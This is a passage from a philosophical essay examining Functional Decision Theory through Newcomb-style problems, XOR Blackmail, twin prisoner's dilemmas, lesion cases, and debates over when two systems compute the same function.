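Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the second step if "effect" means a causal effect, and the third step is part of the story. Schwarz takes them to deny the fourth step and hold that she would find a million dollars. He objects that this is a claim about what an English sentence means, so pointing out that one-boxers do better in the long run does not defend it.

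A visibly full box is a better example to use against FDT than a visibly empty one. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem that its proponents use, the forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. What her decision function returns on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the forecast, so FDT lets her take both. If she sees that box B is full, the natural answer to what she would get by taking both is $1,001,000, but FDT requires a different answer. The argument also works for the original opaque box, whatever is inside.

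Schwarz concedes that a counterfactual can sometimes be given a "backtracking" reading, which reasons from the supposition to what must have been different beforehand, as in "if she had been at the meeting, she would have had to catch the early train". He thinks that if the predictor is highly reliable, one can truly say in this sense that the agent would get a million by one-boxing, a point he credits to Terry Horgan. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it becomes much more natural as the predictor becomes less reliable.

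Yudkowsky and Soares argue against holding the box's contents fixed by imagining a CDT agent who has faced a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing. They object that he has described a perfect predictor making a mistake. This objection is strongest when the predictor is perfect. It loses much of its force if the predictor is right 99% of the time, since a mistake is then merely unlikely.

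To handle fallible predictors, Soares argues that any problem involving one divides into a case where the predictor is right and a case where the predictor is wrong, and that the two are combined the same way under each theory. Any disagreement must therefore already be present in the case where the predictor is right. A causal theorist can accept this and still two-box in that case. If box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, the forecast was right, but it doesn't follow that it would have been right if the agent had taken only one. To conclude that, Soares has to assume that the forecast would have varied with the agent's choice, which the causal theorist disputes.

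Schwarz has another reason to think that FDT can't be about what would happen if the agent acted. Suppose a man has a ruinous secret, and a blackmailer who is good at predicting her victims demands a small payment. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such demands. The scenario that counts in favour of refusing is one in which nobody blackmails him and he refuses nothing. But in any scenario about what would happen if he refused, he does refuse, so this can't be such a scenario.

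Schwarz therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop all claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and instead to evaluate the act by supposing that FDT returns it in the problem at hand. The advice seems right, and the conditionals in Levinstein and Soares's 2020 paper already have roughly this form, since they begin "if my algorithm on this input returned *a*". An FDT agent can then agree with Schwarz about the box and still leave the thousand. But she can no longer defend her choice by saying that she would be poorer if she took both. She needs a separate argument that suppositions about her algorithm, rather than about her act, should guide her.

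### Whether the function comes first

Another objection, from a forum discussion of subjunctive dependence, is that the relation gets the order of explanation backwards. The objector says that a physical system's behavior determines which function describes it, rather than the function determining the behavior.

The post's author replied that a brain implements a decision procedure, which determines what the body does. For example, when someone decides to lift her left hand, it goes up. He added that FDT involves no backward causation.

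The objector agreed that a physical process in the brain determines what the body does. But he said the mathematical function only summarizes what that process would produce for each input, so the process determines the function. The reply about the raised hand doesn't address this, because it supports only the link from brain to body, which nobody had denied.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT's case for cooperating depends on what determines which function an agent computes. Suppose both twins in fact defect. If an agent's behaviour, including her present choice, determines which function she computes, then supposing that she cooperates means supposing that she computes a different function. Her twin would still compute the old function and defect. FDT supports cooperation only if the function stays the same and its output changes, which requires something other than her present choice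 to determine which function she computes.

The calculators on Mars and Venus give FDT some support here. The observer expects the displays to match before she learns the product, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one display from the other. That pattern fits arrows running from the product to the displays. If the arrows ran the other way, she should regard the displays as unrelated until she learned the product. But she already knows that both machines multiply, and the objector is asking what makes that true.

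The makers' intentions settle which function a calculator computes. They meant it to multiply, so a wrong product is a fault rather than evidence that it computes some other function. The objector accepts something similar for programs, and is willing to say, at least roughly, that the squaring function influences the output of code written to square numbers. But people evolved, and nobody designed them to compute a particular function. A defender of FDT could appeal instead to how the agent reasons, or to what she would do in other situations, so long as this settles which function she computes without relying on the choice she is about to make.

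## How it differs from statistical correlation

Calculators can also match in ways that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the scribe's calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had picked a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink. But if 6288 + 1048 had equalled some other number, a working calculator in either city would have displayed that number.

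The example suggests a test for whether a match is more than a correlation. A match passes if it would still hold had a function returned a different output, with everything that depends on that output changed too. If the scribe's decision function had returned "buy the green one", the Paris calculator would be green and the Tokyo calculator pink, so the colours would no longer match. The displays would still match whatever the sum had come to. The forum post *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* makes a related proposal to count only the correlations that survive a choice of the agent's source code.

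A match can fail this test even if it is perfectly reliable. Suppose one factory made both calculators and paints everything pink. Anyone who saw one could then confidently predict the colour of the other. But if the scribe had repainted hers, the other calculator would still be pink. Both would have been a different colour if the factory had ordered different paint, but the test holds that common cause fixed.

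The smoking lesion case is like the factory case. An FDT agent gives cancer the same probability, *p*, whether she supposes that her decision function returns "smoke" or "refrain", because neither output would change whether she has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares later work this out in more detail, because the lesion affects how much the agent likes smoking, and her preferences are part of the input to her decision function. In their model, she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, and she can't tell which preferences she has. She asks what her function should return when its input contains the smoker's preferences. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, returning "smoke" for that input gains her $1,000 in 20% of cases, for an expected gain of $200. Returning "smoke" doesn't change the 20%, because the function's output doesn't affect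 whether she has the lesion.

They also call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused". If the agent lived among people who all followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking couldn't be correlated with anything. The statistics that worry an EDT agent must therefore come from people who decide differently from her.

### Forecasts from eye colour and nationality

The forecast by the predictor who uses only eye colour also fails the test. If a blue-eyed agent's decision function returned "one box", her eyes would still be blue and box B would still be empty, so Levinstein and Soares say she should take both boxes.

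An EDT agent who knew her eye colour and the predictor's method would take both boxes as well, since she would learn nothing more about box B from her choice. The theories disagree when she doesn't know her eye colour. Suppose half of all people have blue eyes and 99% of them take both boxes, while 99% of everyone else takes one. The predictor fills box B for everyone whose eyes aren't blue. If the agent learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% sure that her eyes weren't blue, so an EDT agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, just as in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent puts the chance of blue eyes at 50% whichever option she considers, so she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, and takes both boxes.

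This predictor is right 99% of the time, like Nozick's, but the FDT agent treats the two differently. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks this undermines the theory. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how the agent has chosen before, or paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it harder to leave. None of these predictors runs or represents the agent's algorithm. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. But the wish to one-box was supposed to motivate FDT, and it never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

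Several commenters on his post accepted the two-boxing verdict for the nationality case and denied that it was a problem. If the predictor never fills the box for an English person, an English person who takes one box just leaves $1,000 behind. That seems right once the agent knows the predictor's method, but it means FDT gives no support to people who want to one-box simply because the predictor is usually correct.

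MacAskill's examples aren't all alike, though. A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is using earlier outputs of her decision function. If the agent faced the same problem last year, with the same beliefs and goals, supposing that her function returns "one box" on this input means supposing that it returned "one box" last year too. Her record of past choices would then be different, and so the forecast would be too.

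Even a prediction based on nationality might depend partly on what the agent decides. One commenter imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale partly explains why a particular Scot two-boxes. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, perhaps theirs would have too. Suppose the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box. The shift would then add ten percentage points to her chance of a million, which is worth $100,000, far more than the $1,000 she gives up by one-boxing. If the predictor instead goes by what the majority of Scots do, a ten-point shift usually changes nothing. A description like "the predictor goes by nationality" can therefore leave out details that determine whether the forecast depends on the agent's function.

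### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion. They and Levinstein and Soares make the case against EDT with a problem called XOR Blackmail, which comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

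- the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites and the agent will not pay on receiving it.

The agent receives the letter, which explains this rule, and has to decide whether to pay. (In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) For simplicity, this example assumes that the predictor never errs.

An EDT agent who has received the letter reasons that if she pays, her house has no termites and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. In the lesion problem, an EDT agent can avoid the wrong choice by noticing her craving, but here she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

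An FDT agent supposes that her decision function returns "pay" and then that it returns "refuse". The output affects when the letter arrives, because the predictor forecasts it, but it doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Levinstein and Soares therefore use the same probability of termites in both calculations:

U(pay) = −1,001,000 × P(termites) − 1,000 × P(no termites)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000 × P(termites)

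Paying is worse by exactly $1,000 whatever the probability of termites is. At 10%, for example, paying is worth −$101,000 and refusing −$100,000.

The first formula slightly overstates the cost of paying. It includes a payment when the agent has termites, but an agent who would pay never gets the letter in that case. If we count only the payments she would make, paying is worth −1,000,000 × P(termites) − 1,000 × P(no termites), or −$100,900 when the probability of termites is 10%. Refusing is still better by $900.

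The correlation that EDT relies on is easier to see in a large group. Take 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, with termites in 10% of the houses in each group. If the predictor applies her rule to all of them, the results are:

| | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters sent | 900, all to houses without termites | 100, all to houses with termites |
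| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Payments to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |

Among people who receive a letter, every payer has a termite-free house and every refuser has an infested one. An EDT agent who has received the letter takes this correlation into account. But among all payers and refusers, including those who receive no letter, termites are equally common in both groups. The correlation appears only because the predictor chooses whom to write to. An agent who switched from paying to refusing would change whether she gets a letter, but not whether her house has termites. The FDT agent therefore treats the letter, but not the termites, as depending on her output.

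If an EDT agent could choose her response before she knew whether a letter was coming, she would choose to refuse, since at that point refusing is no evidence of termites. She changes her mind when the letter arrives, although it gives her no new way to protect her house.

A CDT agent who gets the letter also refuses to pay, but she and an FDT agent disagree about what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and she would have lost another $1,000. An FDT agent in the same position agrees about the termites but thinks the predictor would not have written to her, because its forecast would have been different.

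Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which the correlation comes from the agent's own expectations. The agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. She then thinks that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so she expects that taking it would mean a net loss of $900. An EDT agent with this belief takes the $1, which makes the belief true. An FDT agent notices that cosmic rays would be just as rare if her function returned "take the $100", so she takes the $100 and almost certainly avoids the check-up.

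### Traits that shape the decision

Termites and eye colour obviously aren't part of how an agent reasons. The test is harder to apply to a trait that influences her decision, because the trait might depend on her decision function or be one of its causes.

In Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, Levinstein and Soares draw different graphs for CDT and FDT. In the CDT graph, psychopathy is a fixed fact with arrows to the agent's act and to how well things turn out for her. In their preferred FDT graph, an arrow runs from the output of her decision function to psychopathy. They also allow an alternative FDT graph without that arrow.

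The choice of graph can change whether the agent should press the button. Suppose living in a world without psychopaths is worth 20 to her, dying is worth −1,000, and 1% of people are psychopaths. If psychopathy depends on her function's output, pressing means that she is a psychopath and dies, which is worth −1,000. If psychopathy is instead upstream of the function in the graph, her chance of being a psychopath stays at 1% when she supposes that the function returns "press". Pressing is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8, so she should press.

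Levinstein and Soares prefer the graph with the arrow because they take psychopathy to be a disposition to act in certain ways. But a disposition shows up across many situations, and the agent is supposing a different output in only one. Her function might return "press" here and considerate acts everywhere else, which would make her an ordinary person who acts terribly in one situation. The supposition makes her a psychopath only if this one act is enough by itself or her outputs in similar situations change with it.

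Schwarz asks a related question about FDT in general: can we suppose that the function returns something different in one problem while holding fixed what it returns in another? He points out that if we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

The causal theorist James Joyce discussed the second hard case, Murder Lesion, in 2012. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred and cares only about what would be best for her country. Some 20% of people have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake when they shoot. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss makes Alfred crueller and is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0.

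If the agent learned that she had shot, she would give herself a two-thirds chance of having the lesion. She would expect −30 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3, or about −16.7, so an EDT agent doesn't shoot. If she holds the chance of a lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. A CDT agent starts with that value, but as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and shooting looks worse. On Joyce's account, she settles at a 25% probability of having the lesion, where the two options look equally good.

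One might expect to get an FDT graph by replacing the agent's act with her function's output and keeping the arrow from the lesion. FDT would then inherit CDT's difficulty. Levinstein and Soares reject that graph because the function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, and a lesion can't alter a mathematical fact. If the lesion influences what she does, it has to do so in some other way. They give one version of how this could work, out of many possible ones:

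1. Everyone has one of two built-in algorithms, a shooter's or an abstainer's. Someone with the lesion has the shooter's with probability *x*, and someone without it has the abstainer's with probability *x*.
2. With probability *y*, the algorithm acts automatically. The shooter's fires and the abstainer's holds fire, whatever FDT recommends.
3. The rest of the time, both algorithms do what FDT recommends.

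FDT's recommendation matters only in the third step. People with and without the lesion are equally likely to reach that step, so the chance of a lesion there is still 20% and shooting is worth 2. Since the agent reaches it with probability 1 − *y*, recommending "shoot" adds 2 − 2*y* to her expected payoff, so FDT recommends shooting.

Suppose *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.8. If FDT recommends shooting, 92% of people with the lesion shoot, and so do 28% of people without it. About 45% of those who shoot have the lesion, and shooters get about −8 on average, which is worse than not shooting. But most of them fired automatically. Changing the recommendation to "abstain" would not have stopped those people, and it would have lowered the population's average payoff by 0.4. Levinstein and Soares accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attribute this to factors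 outside FDT's control.

That defence works for their version, but it doesn't fit the story's statistics. When FDT recommends shooting, the shooting rates for people with and without the lesion add up to 2 − *y*, which is never less than 1, but in the story they add up to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The story's figures would fit a population in which FDT recommended abstaining, with *y* = 0.9 and *x* = 8/9, but it doesn't. So the figures must describe people who decide some other way, although the story makes the agent a random member of the population. Yudkowsky and Soares criticised the smoking lesion for the same fault.

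In both cases, the direction of dependence is determined by what the trait is, not by how strong the correlation is. A lesion is damaged tissue, which would be there whatever the agent's function returned. It can change the function's input, as in the smoking case, or bypass the function, as it does here. Psychopathy, if it consists in what someone would do, would be different if the function returned something different. Many ordinary words for character cover both kinds of trait. For example, "having the nerve to shoot" depends on the function's output if it means being disposed to shoot, but not if it means having a slow pulse under stress.

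Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the act, which at least isn't mathematically impossible. This would directly give Levinstein and Soares the answer they want in the psychopath case. But in Murder Lesion, the lesion makes some people the kind who shoot, so we would have to decide whether supposing that the agent is that kind should also change the chance that she has the lesion. We avoid that question if we hold the function fixed and vary only its output, provided we know which function the agent computes.

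### A series of cases without a sharp line

According to MacAskill, FDT treats mere statistical regularities very differently from predictions, even though there is no sharp line between them. He gives two series of cases to show this.

In the first, a physical process S, such as a lesion, tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. An FDT agent regards this as a regularity and takes both boxes. Now suppose S affects the money through another agent, who fills the box if she sees that S will make the chooser take one box. MacAskill presumes that a defender of FDT will now want to one-box, because somebody is making a prediction. But it seems arbitrary that it should matter whether the influence passes through an agent. She might understand what she is doing fully, partly or not at all, and the verdict would have to change at some point in that range.

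In the second series, S itself becomes slightly more complicated and slightly more like a predictor with each case. At some point, a tiny change in S's physical make-up would switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

*The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a forum post by Heighn, replies that what matters is subjunctive dependence, not whether an agent makes the prediction, and that there is no such dependence between S and the person choosing. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly argues that S remains upstream of the decision whether or not somebody looks at it. If so, an FDT agent takes both boxes throughout the first series, and there is no jump.

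This is right if the go-between relies on statistics, for example by filling the box for everyone with the lesion because most of them one-box. She is then like the predictor who checks eye colour. But she might instead predict what S will lead the chooser to do by working through the chooser's reasoning. If S is the state of the chooser's brain, that is more or less what Newcomb's predictor does. Her forecast then depends on the chooser's function, although Heighn is still right that S doesn't.

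So the go-between's understanding doesn't affect whether a forecast depends on the chooser's function. A clerk who runs an exact simulation of the chooser and copies down the result without knowing what it means produces a forecast that does depend on it, while a brilliant statistician who has only an eye chart does not produce such a forecast. This answers the charge that FDT gives agents a special status.

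The second series is harder, because S begins as a lesion and ends as something that models the chooser. Commenters replied that any rule for choosing the best option produces jumps. If one of two hotels raises its price a penny at a time, a sensible guest will at some point switch to the other. CDT's recommendations can jump too. Suppose a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, and CDT recommends a different act in each. If the coin's bias changes gradually, the recommendation will switch at some point.

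How well this reply works depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which the chance of a full box rises when the function's output changes from two-boxing to one-boxing. One-boxing is worth *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so the recommendation switches at *d* = 0.001. If *d* grows smoothly along the series, the two options are worth almost the same near the switch, as the hotels are, so choosing the wrong one there costs very little.

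But if S either computes the chooser's function or doesn't, *d* might jump from 0 to 0.98. One-boxing would go from $1,000 worse to $979,000 better because of a physical change that might go unnoticed. The hotel comparison doesn't help with this jump. MacAskill's argument therefore still counts against a strict reading on which dependence requires computing exactly the same function. It doesn't rule out a graded relation, but that relation still has to be specified. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, and that no full theory of it exists yet.

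The same gap affects Levinstein and Soares's own examples. They hold that Death's appointment book depends on the agent's function, while a forecast based on her eye colour doesn't. We can imagine a series of books running from one case to the other. The first records only eye colour, the next adds nationality, later ones add the agent's past choices and what her friends say about her, and the last contains enough detail to reconstruct her reasoning. Levinstein and Soares classify the books at either end, but they have no general rule for those in the middle.

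## Imperfect copies and copies in a different code

Few agents face an exact copy of themselves, so FDT needs subjunctive dependence to hold between imperfect copies too. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that errors in the predictor's model, or randomness in the agent's behaviour, weaken the link between prediction and choice but don't break it, just as occasional malfunctions weaken but don't break the link between two calculators' outputs.

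The comparison covers only imperfect copies that sometimes fail, such as an adding machine that a cosmic ray occasionally disrupts. It doesn't cover a calculator that rounds every total to the nearest hundred, which never fails but doesn't compute addition. Given 6288 and 1048, which sum to 7336, that calculator shows 7300, and it would still have shown 7300 if the sum had been 7337.

The fallible predictor in the 2017 paper is like the adding machine that sometimes fails, because 1% of the time her forecast is the opposite of what the agent's function returns. That setup doesn't cover a predictor who is like the rounding calculator, in that her model of the agent works perfectly but leaves out some details.

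### How much dependence is enough

With noise of this simple kind, we can work out how much dependence an agent needs before she should cooperate with her twin. Let *x* be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent's function returns "cooperate", and *y* the probability that the twin cooperates if it returns "defect". With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma,

U(cooperate) = *x* × $1,000,000

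U(defect) = *y* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *y*) × $1,000 = *y* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Cooperating is better when *x* − *y* is above 0.001, the same threshold as for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the twin runs the agent's function with probability *r* and otherwise decides for herself, cooperating with probability *b*. Then *x* is *r* + (1 − *r*) × *b*, and *y* is (1 − *r*) × *b*. The difference between *x* and *y* is *r*, so the agent should cooperate when *r* is above 0.001. For example, if *r* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.3, cooperating is worth $307,000 and defecting $298,000. If the twin always defects when she decides for herself, the figures fall to $10,000 and $1,000, but the advantage of cooperating is still $9,000.

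We can also describe the twin as matching the agent's output with probability *q*, whatever that output is. Then *x* is *q* and *y* is 1 − *q*, and the agent should cooperate when *q* is above 0.5005. The two thresholds are equivalent, because a twin who runs the agent's function 0.1% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin will match her 50.05% of the time. Lewis found that EDT starts to favour leaving the thousand at the same accuracy, 50.05%. EDT and FDT have the same threshold here because the twin's choice is correlated with the agent's only through their shared function.

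The threshold is this low only because the twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, while defecting pays just an extra $1,000. If the twin's cooperation were worth $2,000 instead, *r* would have to be above 0.5. A rough guess at *r* is good enough for the original dilemma, but it may not be when the two amounts are closer.

The noise can also be in the agent. In the version of Murder Lesion that Levinstein and Soares describe, the agent follows FDT's recommendation only part of the time. Suppose the agent's function in the twin case controls her own act with probability *s*, and her act is otherwise automatic. Returning "cooperate" then costs her *s* × $1,000 on average and still gains her *r* × $1,000,000. An agent who acts on her own reasoning half the time should therefore cooperate when *r* is above 0.0005.

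These calculations work differently for a twin whose choice is correlated with the agent's only through their upbringing. Suppose that half of all people grow up in trusting homes and 90% of them cooperate, while the other half grow up in suspicious homes and 10% of them cooperate. The agent and her twin grew up in the same home, but she doesn't know which kind. Given the kind of home, their choices are independent. Their choices will then match 82% of the time. An agent and a twin who runs her function 64% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin will also match 82% of the time.

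| | Twin who runs the agent's function 64% of the time | Twin who shares only her upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match | 82% | 82% |
| Value to an EDT agent of cooperating | $820,000 | $820,000 |
| Value to an EDT agent of defecting | $181,000 | $181,000 |
| Value to an FDT agent of cooperating | $820,000 | $500,000 |
| Value to an FDT agent of defecting | $181,000 | $501,000 |

For the twin who shares only the agent's upbringing, *r* is 0. An FDT agent thinks this twin has a 50% chance of cooperating whatever her own function returns, so she defects. She would cooperate with a twin who matched her 51% of the time if the match came from their shared function.

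The formulas therefore assume that the agent already knows how much of a match comes from the shared function. She can't learn this from a record of how often the twins have matched, since the record could be the same in both columns. Knowing that the twins grew up together isn't enough either. If their parents taught them the same way of weighing reasons, their upbringing may be why they compute the same function, and *r* could be high. The value of *r* is 0 only if the upbringing affects their choices in some other way, perhaps by giving both a habit of refusing strangers before thinking about it.

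### Copies that leave something out

In all these cases, *r* is the probability that the twin runs exactly the agent's function. A twin who always runs a slightly different function therefore has an *r* of 0, however alike the two are. Levinstein and Soares don't want FDT to treat her choice as independent of the agent's. In their twin case, they allow that the other player may be running only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They also hold that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, its output should still vary with the agent's. They think the missing theory of similarity can wait, because the right dependences are clear in the cases they discuss.

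It is unclear what that theory would measure. One candidate is how often two functions give the same output, but this can overstate or understate how much one depends on the other. A twin who decides exactly as the agent does, except that she always defects in twin dilemmas, matches the agent on nearly every input. Yet in a twin dilemma, nothing the agent's function returns would change her choice. A contrary twin, who works out what the agent's function returns and does the opposite, never matches the agent, but her choice depends completely on that function. An FDT agent should defect against her, because defecting yields $1,001,000 and cooperating yields nothing.

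Comparing the steps of two programs doesn't work either. A calculator that adds column by column and one that looks up totals in a table have few steps in common, yet they always give the same answer. But changing a single character in a program can reverse everything it returns.

A third approach is to ask directly what the approximation would return if the agent's function returned something else. The answer may depend, though, on why the agent's function did so. Suppose the agent weighs five considerations, her twin weighs only four of them, and both conclude that they should cooperate. If the agent had concluded "defect" because one of the four shared considerations weighed differently, the twin might well have defected too, whereas if the fifth consideration had changed her conclusion, the twin would still have cooperated. But an FDT agent supposes only that her function returned "defect",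 and the theory doesn't specify why.

The agent could give each consideration an equal chance of having made the difference. If changing any of the four shared ones would also change the twin's choice, *x* − *y* would then be 0.8. That number is close to arbitrary, but in the original dilemma any number above 0.001 leads to the same choice. But if the stakes put the threshold at 0.5, she would need a reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.4, and she doesn't have one.

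Newcomb's problem has the same gap if the predictor's model is not an exact simulation, and no realistic model would be. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT a promissory note rather than a new decision theory, because without an account of the dependence we cannot tell what FDT recommends even in the cases that motivated it. This criticism is too harsh for exact copies, which the lock-step requirement covers, and for cases where any plausible amount of dependence would lead to the same recommendation. It seems fair for approximate copies when the payoffs are close enough that the recommendation turns on the amount of dependence.

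### The foreign calculator

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. When someone adds 6288 and 1048 on it, it shows −7336.

If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, which is a different function from addition. But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave negative numbers unmarked, both calculators compute addition and differ only in notation.

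MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running. There are just two physical processes, and what each one computes depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs. He argues that the same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent. On one interpretation of its symbols, the simulation ran the agent's algorithm and FDT recommends one-boxing, while on another it ran a different algorithm and FDT recommends two-boxing. Since he regards the choice of interpretation as arbitrary, he concludes that FDT's recommendation is indeterminate.

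The conclusion about Newcomb's problem doesn't follow on the broad reading of subjunctive dependence. If the sum had been 7337, the foreign calculator would have shown −7337, whatever the minus sign means there. Similarly, suppose the predictor's simulation prints "both boxes" whenever it selects one box, and the predictor, who knows this, fills box B when she sees "both boxes". We could describe the simulation as computing the agent's function in a strange notation, or a function that always returns the opposite. Either way, box B is full if the agent's function returns one-boxing and empty if it returns two-boxing, so an FDT agent takes one box.

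Defenders of FDT often say that the two calculators share a subfunction, a function whose result a longer calculation uses. The foreign calculator has to find the sum before it can attach the wrong sign, so its display depends on addition even if it computes something else overall. Even if we could just as well describe the ordinary calculator as finding the negative of the sum and then dropping the sign, both displays would then depend on that negative.

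Soares gives a similar example in *notes on can you control the past*. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and someone else later uses a different calculator to check whether 1331 is prime. If the later calculator tries the small primes in order, it will also check whether 7 divides 1331, so the two calculators share a step even though they are answering different questions.

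A shared step isn't always enough for dependence. Since 1331 is 11 × 11 × 11, the later calculator would report "not prime" whether or not 7 divided it. If both people had asked about 1327, which is prime, the step would have mattered, because the later calculator would have reported "not prime" if 7 had divided 1327. Two systems that share a subfunction therefore have linked outputs only if a change in the subfunction's result would change both outputs.

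Even with that condition, shared subfunctions are too easy to find. With a long enough table of correspondences, we could describe almost anything that changes as finding a sum and then converting it into something else. For example, a clock's hands could stand for totals if someone wrote down which position went with which total. MacAskill makes this point about computation in general. Most accounts of when a physical process computes something require a mapping from its physical states to the states of the computation. Many such mappings usually exist, so a great many processes would each be running many algorithms at once.

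His example is a process in the US economy that happens to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. When an agent imagined her function returning a different output, she would also have to imagine the economy going differently. Suppose one mapping pairs the output "defect" with an economic boom worth $10,000,000 to her. Under FDT, she should then defect even against an exact copy of herself. If a different mapping pairs the boom with "cooperate", she should cooperate. It would be absurd for her choice to depend on which mapping we use.

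A defender can restrict which mappings count. If a twin's program is in a language that differs from the agent's only by swapping capital and small letters, one short rule translates every program between the two, and someone can apply it without knowing what any program returns. By contrast, whoever writes the table for the clock has to do the sums herself. A defender can also require the mapping to work for inputs that never came up, which would rule out a part of the economy that resembled the agent's reasoning on a single occasion. These restrictions deal with coincidences, but some systems reliably compute more than one function, each under a simple mapping.

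### One circuit and two functions

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, discuss two ways it can be unclear what a physical system computes. One is that the answer can depend on how the system's states are labelled, as with the foreign calculator. For example, an electronic gate might give a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, the gate computes "and", since it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, it computes "or". The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini regards this as harmless, because relabelling a system's states doesn't change how it works or what it can do.

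The other problem is which physical states to group together. The philosopher Oron Shagrir devised a circuit with three voltage ranges that raises this problem. Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium in every other case. If we describe the circuit using only 0 and 1, with low always as 0 and high always as 1, we still have to decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1.

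| Inputs | Output | If medium counts as 1 | If medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

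The circuit computes "or" if medium counts as 1, and "and" if medium counts as 0. Both mappings are short and work for every input, so the restrictions that excluded the clock allow both. If an agent's choice depended on such a circuit and her twin's on an ordinary "and" gate, whether the circuit and the gate computed the same function would depend on whether we counted medium as 1 or 0.

Piccinini argues that a system usually computes the function that uses all its distinct states, which here is the three-valued one. Fresco and colleagues reply that systems don't always work at full capacity. The part of a computer's processor that does arithmetic, for instance, typically has more inputs than it needs for any one operation. Shagrir instead appeals to what the circuit's states represent. Fresco and colleagues want an answer that doesn't rely on representation, so they appeal to the job that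 evolution or design gave the system in its wider setting. They look at the system's own workings first, and turn to its surroundings only if those workings don't settle which function it computes.

The main example is an imaginary plankton with two light sensors, whose movements follow the same pattern as the circuit. It drifts when both sensors detect no light, swims upward when both detect bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. When it is looking for food near the surface, only swimming upward matters, so its visual system computes "and". When it needs to get away from competitors, any movement will do, so the same system computes "or".

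The proposal gives sensible answers to MacAskill's examples. If people in the foreign country built their calculator to add, and they read an unmarked number as negative, it adds. A predictor builds her simulation to find out what the agent will choose, so its function is to reproduce the agent's output in whatever notation she finds convenient. No part of the US economy has the function of working out whether someone will cooperate with her twin. In each case, the system's use or history determines the interpretation, so it isn't arbitrary.

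But a system's job isn't always a good guide to what it will do. Fresco and colleagues accept that if half the plankton moved to a place where nothing used the visual system's output, the system would no longer be computing anything, even though it had not changed physically. By the same reasoning, if an exact physical duplicate of an agent formed by chance on a distant planet, it might not count as computing her decision function, because it would have no history of selection or design. Yet given the same inputs, it would choose as she does, and FDT ought to treat it as her twin.

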